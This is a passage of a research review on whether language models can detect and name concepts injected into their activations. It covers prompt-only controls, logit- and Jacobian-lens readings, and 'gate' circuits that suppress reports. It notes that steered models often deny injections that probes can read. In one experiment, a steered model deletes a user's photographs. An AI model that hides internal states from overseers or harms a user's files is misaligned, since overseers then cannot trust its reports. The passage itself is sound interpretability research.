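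A check of this kind might catch a production failure in which a network settled on "blue" but produced "yellow". But the experiment shows that the check can give the wrong result, since the model accepted a word it had never chosen. The experiment also doesn't establish that the model consulted a stored intention. The vector altered the model's representation of the sentence, which may have made "bread" seem like a natural response. The model could then have judged the word by how well it fitted the altered sentence, without any record of what it had been about to say. Lindsey checked that the model could still transcribe the sentence, but this doesn't rule out such a change at a higher level of processing.

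The effect was strongest just over halfway through the network, while the layer that worked best in the other two experiments had little effect here. The three kinds of report therefore probably don't all rely on one general ability to inspect internal states.

### A control that changes only the prompt

A model that says "yes" on injected trials and "no" on normal ones may be detecting that someone altered its activations, or that its state is unusual for the context. If these are the only two kinds of trial, both conditions hold on the same trials, so we can't tell which one the model is detecting, even from a perfect hit rate.

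Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, in which the prompt pushes the model towards a concept without any change to the activations. For example, the text before the question tells the model that it is obsessed with apples and must bring them up in every response. They tested five open-weight models and gave each a choice between "no injection" and "injection". The table gives, for three of the models, the share of trials each called an injection.

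| Trial | Activations altered? | Unusual state? | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | no | no | 19.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Injection | yes | yes | 35.8% | 10.9% | 0.0% |
| Prompt only | no | yes | 32.9% | 48.5% | 3.8% |

Llama 3.1 8B barely distinguished prompt-only trials from real injections, and Gemma reported an injection over four times as often on prompt-only trials as on trials with a real injection. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B detected real injections most clearly, but they also reported injections on prompt-only trials. Qwen2.5 72B rarely made this mistake, but it also never reported a real injection.

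One could object that "yes" is a sensible answer when the prompt has just announced an obsession with apples and the only alternative is that nothing happened. Singh and colleagues therefore also offered a third answer, for manipulation through the prompt. With one wording of the instructions, Llama 3.1 70B answered as follows:

| Trial | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
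| Normal | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injection | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Prompt only | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

The researchers count this as a failure, and it does show that the model's reports are unreliable, but the model did better than guessing. It reported interference on 78% of injection trials and 45% of prompt-only trials, compared with 34% of normal ones. When it did report interference, it chose "injection" 52% of the time on injection trials and 38% on prompt-only trials. The model seems fairly able to tell that something happened, but only weakly able to tell what. The rates varied a lot between concepts, and with another wording the same model was near chance.

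The control shows that these reports don't reliably track injections as such, but the models may still be monitoring their states, because an injected "apple" and an apple from the prompt might leave much the same state behind. Singh and colleagues accept that a genuine monitor could register a state's content without registering its origin. But the origin matters for finding a fault. If a model looking at the blue banana correctly reports that yellow is active, we still don't know whether the yellow came from the picture or from the word "banana".

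### An injection that ends before the question

In the detection task, the vector is still present while the model answers, so it could directly affect the choice between "yes" and "no". Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, removed this possibility. They injected a concept into the middle third of the layers of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed a user's message and a prewritten reply. They then switched the injection off, asked whether the model detected an injected thought and measured the probability that the next word was "yes". The transcript is the same with and without the injection, so the injection leaves a trace only in the stored results of earlier positions, which attention can still read.

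With a plain description of the procedure, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2 to 0.3%. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then added a document that explains how earlier states can influence later tokens and quotes the abstract of Lindsey's paper. Now the injection raised the probability from 0.8 to 39.9%. If the document had only made the model readier to say yes, both figures should have risen together. Treating them as false-alarm and hit rates, $d'$ rises from about 0.1 to

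$$z(0.399) - z(0.008) = -0.26 + 2.41 = 2.15,$$

so most of the change is in sensitivity.

The same document had the opposite effect on Llama 3.3 70B, whose balanced accuracy fell from 75.2% to 37.9%, largely because it reported an injection on 97% of trials without one. Qwen-32B still did about as well when the prompt falsely said the researchers had fine-tuned its weights. This agrees with Singh and colleagues' finding that models can't tell much about the kind of interference.

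A model can also answer "no" even though "yes" was favoured at an earlier layer. On injected trials, the logit lens showed "yes" far ahead around layer 60 of 64, before the last few layers reduced its lead. Someone who read only the sampled answers under the plain description would have concluded that the model noticed nothing.

As in Lindsey's study, injection barely shifted obvious answers. But it shifted answers to questions people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. Under several prompts, these answers shifted more than the answer to the question about injection. Injection therefore disturbs uncertain answers, so a shift towards "yes" is ambiguous evidence of detection.

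For stronger evidence, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested whether the network's answer depends on which concept they had injected. They gave the model a numbered list of nine concepts and a "no injection" option, in shuffled order, and used the logit lens at layer 62 to read which number it favoured. They then left out the "no injection" option and computed the mutual information between the injected concept and the answer,

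$$I = H(\text{answer}) - H(\text{answer}\mid\text{injected concept}),$$

where $H$ is uncertainty in bits. If the answer had nothing to do with the injection, $I$ would be 0, and if every concept led to its own answer, $I$ would be $\log_2 9 = 3.17$. It was 0.61 with the plain description, 1.05 with the explanatory document and 1.66 with the best of 24 prompts.

The detailed results for the 1.05-bit figure look rather like a sorting of the concepts into two equal groups, for which one bit is enough. "Programming" got 99.7% of the probability when it was the injected concept, and "truth" got 95.6%. The other seven concepts averaged about 10% when injected, roughly what guessing would give. "Programming" and "truth" also got much of the probability when other concepts were injected. Any consistent link between the injected concept and the answer raises mutual information, even if the answer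 is wrong. For example, the score would rise if injecting "cats" always led to "programming" and injecting "death" always led to "truth". The figure is therefore good evidence that the answer depends on the injected concept, but weaker evidence that the model identifies it.

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald have put forward a simpler explanation even for correct identification, which is that the injected concept may just persist. If "death" is still active at the earlier positions, the entry for "death" in the list may stand out, and the model picks its number without recognising that anyone interfered. Shuffling the numbers rules out a tendency to write the word "death", but not this. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept the point, and add that mutual information was highest under a prompt where detection was at chance. Researchers could test for persistence by showing the model the same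 list and asking for any number at all. If the model still favoured the injected concept's number, its success in the original task would be little evidence that it had noticed an injection.

### A state that changes behaviour but not the report

A model's failure to report a state is more interesting when the state clearly affects its behaviour. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, used a direction that earlier researchers had found by comparing activations on descriptions of pain with those on descriptions of fear, sadness and similar states. He calls it a pain direction, though the name doesn't imply that the models feel anything. When he added it to Qwen2.5-32B's activations and offered the model a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, the model deleted the photographs in 80.2% of trials. With a sadness direction, it deleted them in 29.2%.

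To test self-reports, he added a direction to the model's activations while it read an unrelated task and wrote its answer. In a new turn, he then asked the model what, if anything, had changed. The options were pain, sadness, fear, an unemotional push and nothing. He ran this on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and 32B, and versions of the Qwen models trained further to stop them denying feelings.

A model can infer the state from the text of its altered answer, so Ferrara asked for each report twice. He applied the direction again over the task and the answer in one case, and gave the model only the text in the other. He also used random directions, scaled to disturb the model's predictions as much as the pain direction does.

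The 7- and 8-billion-parameter models never named the pain in 35 of 36 combinations of model, wording and dose. In the remaining combination, Llama named it in 4 of 120 trials, but it also did so in 3 of the same 120 from the text alone. Qwen2.5-32B never named it in 2,880 trials. Results for sadness and fear were little better. Across all three emotions, the smaller models had 108 combinations, and 106 of them contained no trial in which the report was right with the state present and wrong from the text alone. If the true rate of such trials were 2.5%, the chance of seeing none in 120 would be about 5% ($0.975^{120} \approx 0.05$), so any real effect in those combinations is probably below 2.5%.

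Llama sometimes reported a change, but it didn't call the change pain. At the highest dose and with one wording, it reported a change in 8 of 120 trials where the text alone had prompted no such report, an excess of 6.7 points.

The direction was absent while these models answered, so Ferrara repeated the test with it switched on throughout. At about the dose that the earlier researchers had used, one model named pain in 1.9% of reports and the other four never did. At a higher dose, Llama named pain in 37.8% of its reports about itself, but in the control, where it judged the emotional tone of a neutral passage by someone else, it named pain 38.3% of the time. The direction affected whatever the model wrote about emotions, including other people's. Only the specially trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen named pain clearly more often in reports about itself (2.2%) than in judgements of the passage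 (0%).

The high-dose comparison is a weak test because many replies were self-abuse that didn't answer the question. For Llama, the data are compatible with a true difference of nearly 10 points in either direction. The lower dose is more informative, since the models still answered properly. Sadness and fear had more effect on the answers when the direction stayed on. In 6 of 20 comparisons, the models named the injected emotion more often in themselves than in the passage, by up to 30 points, so the lack of self-reported pain doesn't extend to every emotion.

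The state was also still present at the time of the report. At the last token before the report, a probe separated pain from sadness with 98 to 100% accuracy, against 58 to 77% when the model had only the text. Ferrara also trained four of the five models to name the state, using transcripts whose wording was identical in every condition. After training on 80 tasks, they named it correctly on all 40 new ones, so the information could reach the output. But this training taught the models to label particular directions more than to read their own states. In a separate test on directions left out of the training, they were correct at most 6% of the time.

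"Pain" may also have been a poor label for the pain direction. When Llama completed sentences ending in "I feel", the direction never produced words for physical pain. At the working dose, it produced words such as "guilty" or "worthless" in 9 of 10 completions, so "sadness" might have been a better label. But a poor label can't explain the missing reports, because the models mostly chose neither word. With the direction on throughout at the lower dose, 93.6% of Llama's reports and all of Qwen2.5-32B's were that nothing had changed.

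### What a report and a silence are worth

These rates can be used to estimate roughly how strongly a self-report should count as evidence of an injection. Opus 4.1 correctly reported about 20% of injections and gave no false positives in 100 trials, which suggests a false-positive rate below about 3%. A correct report therefore multiplies the odds that there was an injection by at least about seven. If the model reports nothing, the odds fall only slightly, to about 0.8 times what they were.

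The strength of a self-report as evidence of an injection also depends on the alternative explanation. Llama 3.1 8B classified 35.8% of injection trials and 32.9% of prompt-only trials as injections, so its "yes" is only slightly stronger evidence for an injection than for an effect of the prompt. A "yes" from Gemma is more likely to be caused by the prompt than by an injection.

Suppose a model calls a blue banana yellow and later says it had registered blue. If nothing in the follow-up question or the transcript suggests blue, the report is evidence that the colour was active somewhere in the network. It doesn't show that the colour had reached the step that produced "yellow", because a concept can persist and influence a later report without affecting the original answer.

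If the model instead reports noticing no other colour, its report is very weak evidence of an encoding failure. Ferrara's models reported no change even though a probe could read the state almost perfectly and the same direction could make them delete someone's photographs. A missing report would be stronger evidence if the model usually reports this kind of state, under this wording, when researchers know that the state is present.

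## Which stages inside the network produce a self-report

The reply "Yes, I detect an injected thought about bread" contains two claims, that someone injected a thought and that the thought was about bread. A model can be right about the injection (detection) and wrong about the concept (identification). In 2026, one group of researchers argued from behaviour alone that detection and identification depend on different processes, and another traced detection to particular components of a network. This is one of the few cases where researchers can compare a dissociation in a model's self-reports with a circuit.

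### Detection without identification

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's detection task with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models. They varied the layer and strength of the injection, for a total of about 61,600 trials on Qwen and 26,300 on Llama. The rates below exclude incoherent replies.

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
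|---|---|---|
| Detection at the best layer | 53.9% (layer 30) | 31.7% (layer 30) |
| Correct identification at the best layer | 13.9% (layer 70) | 12.9% (layer 30) |
| Claims of detection without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

At layer 30, at least 40% of Qwen's coherent replies reported an injection but gave no concept or the wrong one. "Apple" was the most common wrong concept for both models, making up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong answers and 21.3% of Llama's. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong answers tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts.

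Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that the models detect that something is unusual but can't reliably identify what it is. If detection gave access to the content, they argue, wrong answers should at least resemble the injected concept. But their grading makes such a resemblance hard to find, because they told the grader to accept any answer in the same semantic neighbourhood as the concept and to mark an answer wrong only if it was clearly unrelated. The wrong answers were therefore unrelated to the concept almost by definition.

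The grading doesn't explain why one word dominates, though. Qwen may treat "apple" as a typical word, since it gives "apple" a 97% probability on the prompt "Name a word". Llama gives it 0.01% on the same prompt, so its "apple" answers need another explanation.

A single weak signal could also produce this pattern. Someone who hears a muffled voice through a wall can be sure that a person spoke but still have to guess the word. That doesn't require separate mechanisms for detecting speech and recognising words.

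### Could one process explain both?

Lederman and Mahowald changed the transcript to separate detection from identification. In the standard prompt, the model acknowledges the instructions with "Ok." They replaced that reply with the concept itself, such as "Bread.", which they call priming. In Qwen, priming raised identification by up to 17.7 percentage points (from 6.1 to 23.8% at layer 35) and detection by up to 11.4 (from 22.7 to 34.1% at layer 75). Priming without an injection never led either model to claim that there was one.

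They take the larger gain in identification as evidence of separate mechanisms, but both measures moved in the same direction. As in state-trace analysis, two conditions can't rule out a single underlying variable if both scores rise together. Llama's results at layer 40 are an example. Let $p$ be 0 without priming and 1 with it, and let

$$\text{detection} = \Phi(-0.56 + 0.22\,p), \qquad \text{identification} = \Phi(-1.40 + 0.46\,p),$$

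where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Changing $p$ alone takes detection from 28.8 to 36.7% and identification from 8.1 to 17.4%. The published figures are 28.7 to 36.5% and 8.1 to 17.4%. So the unequal gains may only mean that identification responds more steeply to the same variable. Priming also puts the answer in the transcript, where the model can simply copy it.

The timing of the replies has a similar weakness as evidence. Qwen's wrong answers appeared about 12 words into the reply. Its correct answers appeared after about 15 words when the injection was at layer 20 and about 43 when it was at layer 35. A grader who read the replies word by word found that Qwen usually claimed detection before it named any concept. But the prompt asks about detection first, and a single signal that grew stronger during the reply would reach the level needed for a "yes" before the level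 needed for the right word.

Only one of the four experiments, the one that ended the injection before the reply, had a design that could avoid this objection, and it does so only in part. Lederman and Mahowald ran it on Qwen and counted how often the injected word appeared in the reply. With the injection at layers 50 to 90, ending it early made the word much rarer but changed detection little. At layers 60 and 75, detection did not change significantly. If both measures rose steadily with one variable, equal detection rates should have come with equal rates of mentioning the word. At layer 80, detection rose from 2.4 to 3.6% while mentions of the word fell, but this is a small difference at one of 15 layers.

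However, the experiment found no significant drop in mentions at layers 20 to 40, and Qwen detected injections best at layer 30. The second process also need not involve introspection, because a vector that stays on during the reply makes the model more likely to say the word whether or not it has recognised an injection. The result may therefore separate detection from a direct effect on word production, rather than from a stage that identifies the concept.

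One comparison in the main experiment supports two variables more directly. Qwen's detection was best with the injection at layer 30, and its identification was best at layer 70. Both measures were higher with an injection at either layer than without one, but moving the injection from layer 30 to layer 70 lowered detection and raised identification. This is the reversed association that Dunn and Kirsner asked for. It isn't conclusive, because Qwen produced many incoherent replies around layer 70 and the rates exclude them. In Llama, both measures peaked at the same layer.

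### False answers to control questions

All of this assumes that a model says "yes" because it has detected the injection. As in Lindsey's study, injections rarely made either model say yes to plain questions whose answer was obviously no. But Lederman and Mahowald also wrote questions whose correct answer was no in the style of the injection prompt, with a researcher who would do something on half of the trials. With an injection at layer 30 and the highest strength, Qwen claimed to feel that it had hands in 29% of coherent replies to one such question. In 16.3% of coherent replies to another, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

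These rates are lower than the detection rate at the same layer, so a readiness to accept strange claims doesn't explain every "yes", though it may well explain many of them.

In another control, Qwen and Llama read a transcript of the injection prompt being given to another model, and were asked whether someone had injected a thought into that model. They had no evidence about this, but at many layers they said yes about as often as they did about themselves. At Qwen's early layers, however, it said yes much more often about itself. An earlier version of the paper presented this difference as evidence that the model had direct access to its own states, rather than making an inference it could equally make about another model.

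Lederman and Mahowald have since lost confidence in that reading. The control prompt was much longer because it included a transcript, so they tried equally long prompts to ask Qwen about itself. Detection at the early layers was low with these too, which suggests that length caused the gap. When they used a short prompt to ask about another model, Qwen answered yes far more often than with the long one, though often still less than when asked about itself. Self-reports may still have some advantage, but it depends heavily on the wording of the prompt.

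### A circuit for detection

If detection has its own mechanism, some components should affect detection much more than they affect identification. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for such components in Gemma3-27B. They injected 500 concepts, mostly at layer 37 of the model's 62 layers. To measure identification separately, they began the model's reply with a claim of detection and let the model supply only the concept.

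They found the same difference between layers as in Qwen. Detection was best with injections in the middle of the network, while identification after the prewritten claim kept improving towards the late layers. Detection depended most on the MLP in layer 45. Replacing that MLP's output with its average from runs without an injection reduced detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. That MLP was also the only component that significantly raised detection when they patched its output from an injected run into a normal one.

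To look inside the MLPs, they used transcoders, which are separately trained networks that approximate an MLP with a large number of features, few of them active at once. Each feature $f$ got a score for how much it favours "Yes" over "No",

$$\text{score}_f = a_f\; w_f\cdot(u_{\text{Yes}} - u_{\text{No}}),$$

where $a_f$ is the feature's activity, $w_f$ is the direction it adds to the residual stream, and the $u$ vectors are the two words' rows in the output matrix. Macar and colleagues call the 200 features with the most negative scores gates. Many gates are most active without an injection and become quieter when a strong vector arrives, even if its sign is reversed. In other words, they hold the model to a default answer of "no" until something switches them off.

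They tested this by changing the gates' activity and leaving the rest of the network alone:

| Intervention on the gates | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to their values without an injection | Detection | 39.5% | 10.1% |
| Reset to their values without an injection | Identification after a prewritten "yes" | 57.7% | 46.2% |
| Set to their values with an injection, in a normal run | Claims of detection | about 0% | up to 25.1% |

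The reset removed about three quarters of detection and one fifth of identification. Part of this difference comes from the method, since a feature chosen for favouring "no" will make the model say "no" when turned back up. In the identification test, the "yes" is already in the reply, so the gates have much less to influence. But the choice of features didn't guarantee the result. The 200 features that most favoured "yes" had no meaningful effect on detection, whether the researchers reset them or patched them into normal runs.

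Hundreds of thousands of features in the layers just after the injection switch the gates off. Macar and colleagues call these features evidence carriers, and each responds more strongly as the injection gets stronger in its preferred direction. Removing all the carriers for one important gate roughly doubled the gate's activity on six example concepts, from about 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950. Removing only the highest-ranked carriers reduced detection modestly, which is expected if each carrier supplies a little of the evidence.

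The circuit is also evidence against the idea that some concept vectors simply point in a "yes" direction. If they did, and the difference between two concept vectors triggered a "yes", the opposite difference shouldn't. But both differences triggered detection 23.3% of the time for pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, compared with 3.2% for pairs that it usually missed.

### What post-training adds

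Before post-training, Gemma reported an injection on 42.3% of trials without one and about 40% of trials with one, so its reports didn't distinguish the two. After post-training, it reported an injection on almost no trials without one and on 39% of trials with one. A stricter criterion alone would have lowered both rates, so the post-trained model does discriminate. The gates also responded much more weakly to injection in the base model. The paper's abstract describes the circuit as absent there, but "weaker" fits the measurements better.

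OLMo-3.1-32B is useful here because its developers published copies from each stage of training. The model could not detect injections after supervised fine-tuning, but it could after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one of two replies to the same prompt.

Macar and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned model further in several ways, and subtracted the false positive rate from the detection rate. The difference was +14.4 percentage points after training on preferences, but −13.5 after training the model to imitate only the preferred replies. Shuffling the preferences at random gave +0.6, and reversing them gave −21.8. The training data didn't need to cover any particular subject. The effect seems to depend on the comparison between replies, though they didn't identify how this comparison produces the gates.

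### A "yes" that doesn't reach the reply

A model can deny an injection even when the injection has made "yes" more probable in its middle layers. Lederman and Mahowald applied the logit lens to trials in which Qwen and Llama had answered "no". In the middle layers, the probability of "yes" relative to "no" was much higher than without an injection, and the last layers brought it back down. (The paper is inconsistent about the size of the increase: the main text gives 10 to 1,000 times, and an appendix gives a million to a trillion.) Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found the same kind of late suppression in a smaller Qwen model.

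Middle layers can favour "yes" for reasons unrelated to the question, as Zhang's results on pictures suggested. The controls make that less likely here, because injection generally lowered the relative probability of "yes" on ordinary questions whose answer was "no". A large increase in the ratio of "yes" to "no" doesn't mean that "yes" became the more likely answer. If "yes" starts at a ten-thousandth of the probability of "no", a thousandfold increase in the ratio raises it only to a tenth.

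Gates could explain late suppression. In Gemma, the evidence carriers are most common in layer 38, and the gates lie in layers 45 to 61. In the layers between, the network already contains signs of the injection, but the gates have not yet pushed the answer towards "no". If the carriers don't reduce the gates' activity enough, the answer is "no" despite those signs. This account comes from Gemma, and Qwen and Llama might suppress the "yes" in some other way.

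Gemma, at least, often fails to report injections that it can detect. Weakening the refusal behaviour learned in post-training raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, with false positives at 7.3%. Macar and colleagues also trained a single vector and added it to the network on every trial. On concepts left out of the training, it raised detection by 74.7 percentage points with no false positives. Identification after a prewritten claim of detection rose by only 21.9 points. They think the vector mostly makes the model more assertive in reporting what it could already detect. A "no" from the original model was therefore poor evidence that the injection had left no usable trace.

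### Whether something changed, and where

Free-form replies require a grader, and a model can read its own words as it writes them. Zou, Sun and colleagues avoided both problems in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (September 2026). Their prompt contained ten labelled tokens. They injected a concept at one of these tokens or at none, and the model had to answer with a label or "none". They took the answer from the scores for the first output token.

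Averaged over six kinds of label, Qwen3-4B named the right position on 54% of injected trials, Llama 3.1 8B on 44% and Gemma 3 12B on 66%. Guessing among the ten positions would give 10%. These figures are somewhat inflated because Zou and colleagues kept the 300 concepts that each model located best. Llama also named a position on 37% of trials without an injection.

Accuracy stayed low both when the text contained the concept's word without an injection and when the injected vectors were random ones of the same length. The models were therefore responding to something more specific than an odd word or a large disturbance.

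Zou and colleagues found two groups of attention heads. A set of 32 heads in the middle layers, which they also call gates, affects whether the model reports a position at all. One or two "router" heads in a later layer help select which position it reports. The researchers then took a run without an injection and patched in the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another. The last column below gives the share of all reported positions that matched the injection position in the router heads' run.

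| Model | Gate heads' position | Router heads' position | Each other position | Share matching the routers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.9% | 38.0% | 1.1% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 37.8% | 4.1% | 51% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 40.1% | 2.0% | 66% |

The gate heads' position barely affected the answer. In a run with a real injection, restoring the gate heads to their normal outputs suppressed reports even when the router heads still carried the position.

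This is better evidence for two functions than unequal gains on two behavioural measures, because the experimenters gave the two groups conflicting information and saw which group's information the answer followed. The separation is incomplete because both groups affect how often the model reports a position. "Where" here means a place in the text, so the router heads aren't evidence about how a model identifies the concept.

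The gate heads may also explain why a model reports some injections and misses others. Zou and colleagues compared concepts that the models located well with ones they located badly. An attention head compares its query, a vector computed at its current position, with a key at each position it can read. Injections of the better-located concepts changed the keys only 1.08 to 1.22 times as much as injections of the others, but the query's projection onto the main change was 1.20 to 1.80 times as large. Whether a model reports a change therefore seems to depend partly on how well these heads read it, not just on its size.

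### Which representations can become words

To identify a concept, a model has to turn an internal state into a word. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, asked which parts of a state make this possible, mainly in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer at the same position and later ones, averaged over 1,000 prompts:

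$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

Applying the output layer to $J_\ell h_\ell$ then gives the words that the state tends to make the model say, now or later. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix. Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues call the set of states that combine a few of these directions the J-space.

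Researchers computed concept vectors by Lindsey's method and split each one into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance. They asked Claude to think of a member of some category, such as a sport, and swapped its choice for another before it answered. When they swapped only the J-space parts, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers on 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped only the remainders, scaled to the same size.

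This result partly follows from the method, which defines the J-space by what makes the model say words. The definition less clearly predicts when the effect will appear. When the researchers injected "lightning" while Claude read the question, the model named lightning only at the point in its reply that called for the concept. They had already written the claim of detection for the model, so this test concerns only identification.

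Without an injection, Claude's most likely answer after the prewritten claim was "elephant", and the Jacobian lens already showed "elephant" while the model was reading the question. A default guess may therefore reflect a state that existed before the reply began. Lederman and Mahowald looked for a similar state behind Qwen's guesses of "apple" and found almost no trace of the word without an injection. But they used the logit lens, which can miss what the Jacobian lens finds in earlier layers.

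One experiment comes close to separating detection from identification in ordinary reading. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude eight passages and swapped the J-space direction for each passage's language with the direction for another language, such as Spanish for French. The swap changed Claude's answer on essentially every trial when they asked which language a passage was in, but made almost no difference when they asked whether the passage switched languages partway through. Claude could therefore notice a mismatch without relying on the representation it used to name the language. However, this mismatch was in the text, whereas the gates in Gemma respond to a change in the activations.

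The small size of the J-space part may also explain why the behaviour of Ferrara's silent models changed while their reports did not. The pain direction he added may have acted mostly through parts of the state that don't readily become words. Splitting that direction in the same way and adding each part separately would test this.

### How far the circuits support the behavioural inference

The circuit in Gemma supports Lederman and Mahowald's main claim that detection and identification depend on partly different processes. Resetting the gates impaired detection much more than identification, and the two abilities worked best with injections in different parts of the network. Lederman and Mahowald's experiments made the claim plausible but couldn't establish it, since most of them were compatible with a single signal and two thresholds.

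Only part of the circuit is content-agnostic. The same gates serve many concepts, but some of the carriers that switch them off are specific, such as one for geological terms that responds to "granite". Gemma detected "trees" on 97% of trials and "monuments" on none, so the concept strongly affects whether detection succeeds, even if a "yes" doesn't identify the concept.

The findings also come from different models and may not describe a single circuit. The behavioural dissociation comes from Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, the MLP gates from Gemma3-27B, the attention heads from models of at most 12 billion parameters, and the J-space from Claude. Macar and colleagues found no single attention head that mattered much, whereas Zou and colleagues found small groups of heads that did. The two results may be compatible, because testing heads one at a time can miss a group whose members compensate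 for each other. The position task also requires attention to carry information from the injected token to the answer. Both teams use the term "gate", but that isn't evidence that they found the same mechanism.

A direct test would repeat the priming experiment in Gemma with the gates held at their values from the unprimed run. If detection and identification are separate, as Lederman and Mahowald suppose, priming should still improve identification after a prewritten "yes", but most of its effect on detection should disappear. If the improvement in identification disappeared too, the single-process explanation would look much stronger.
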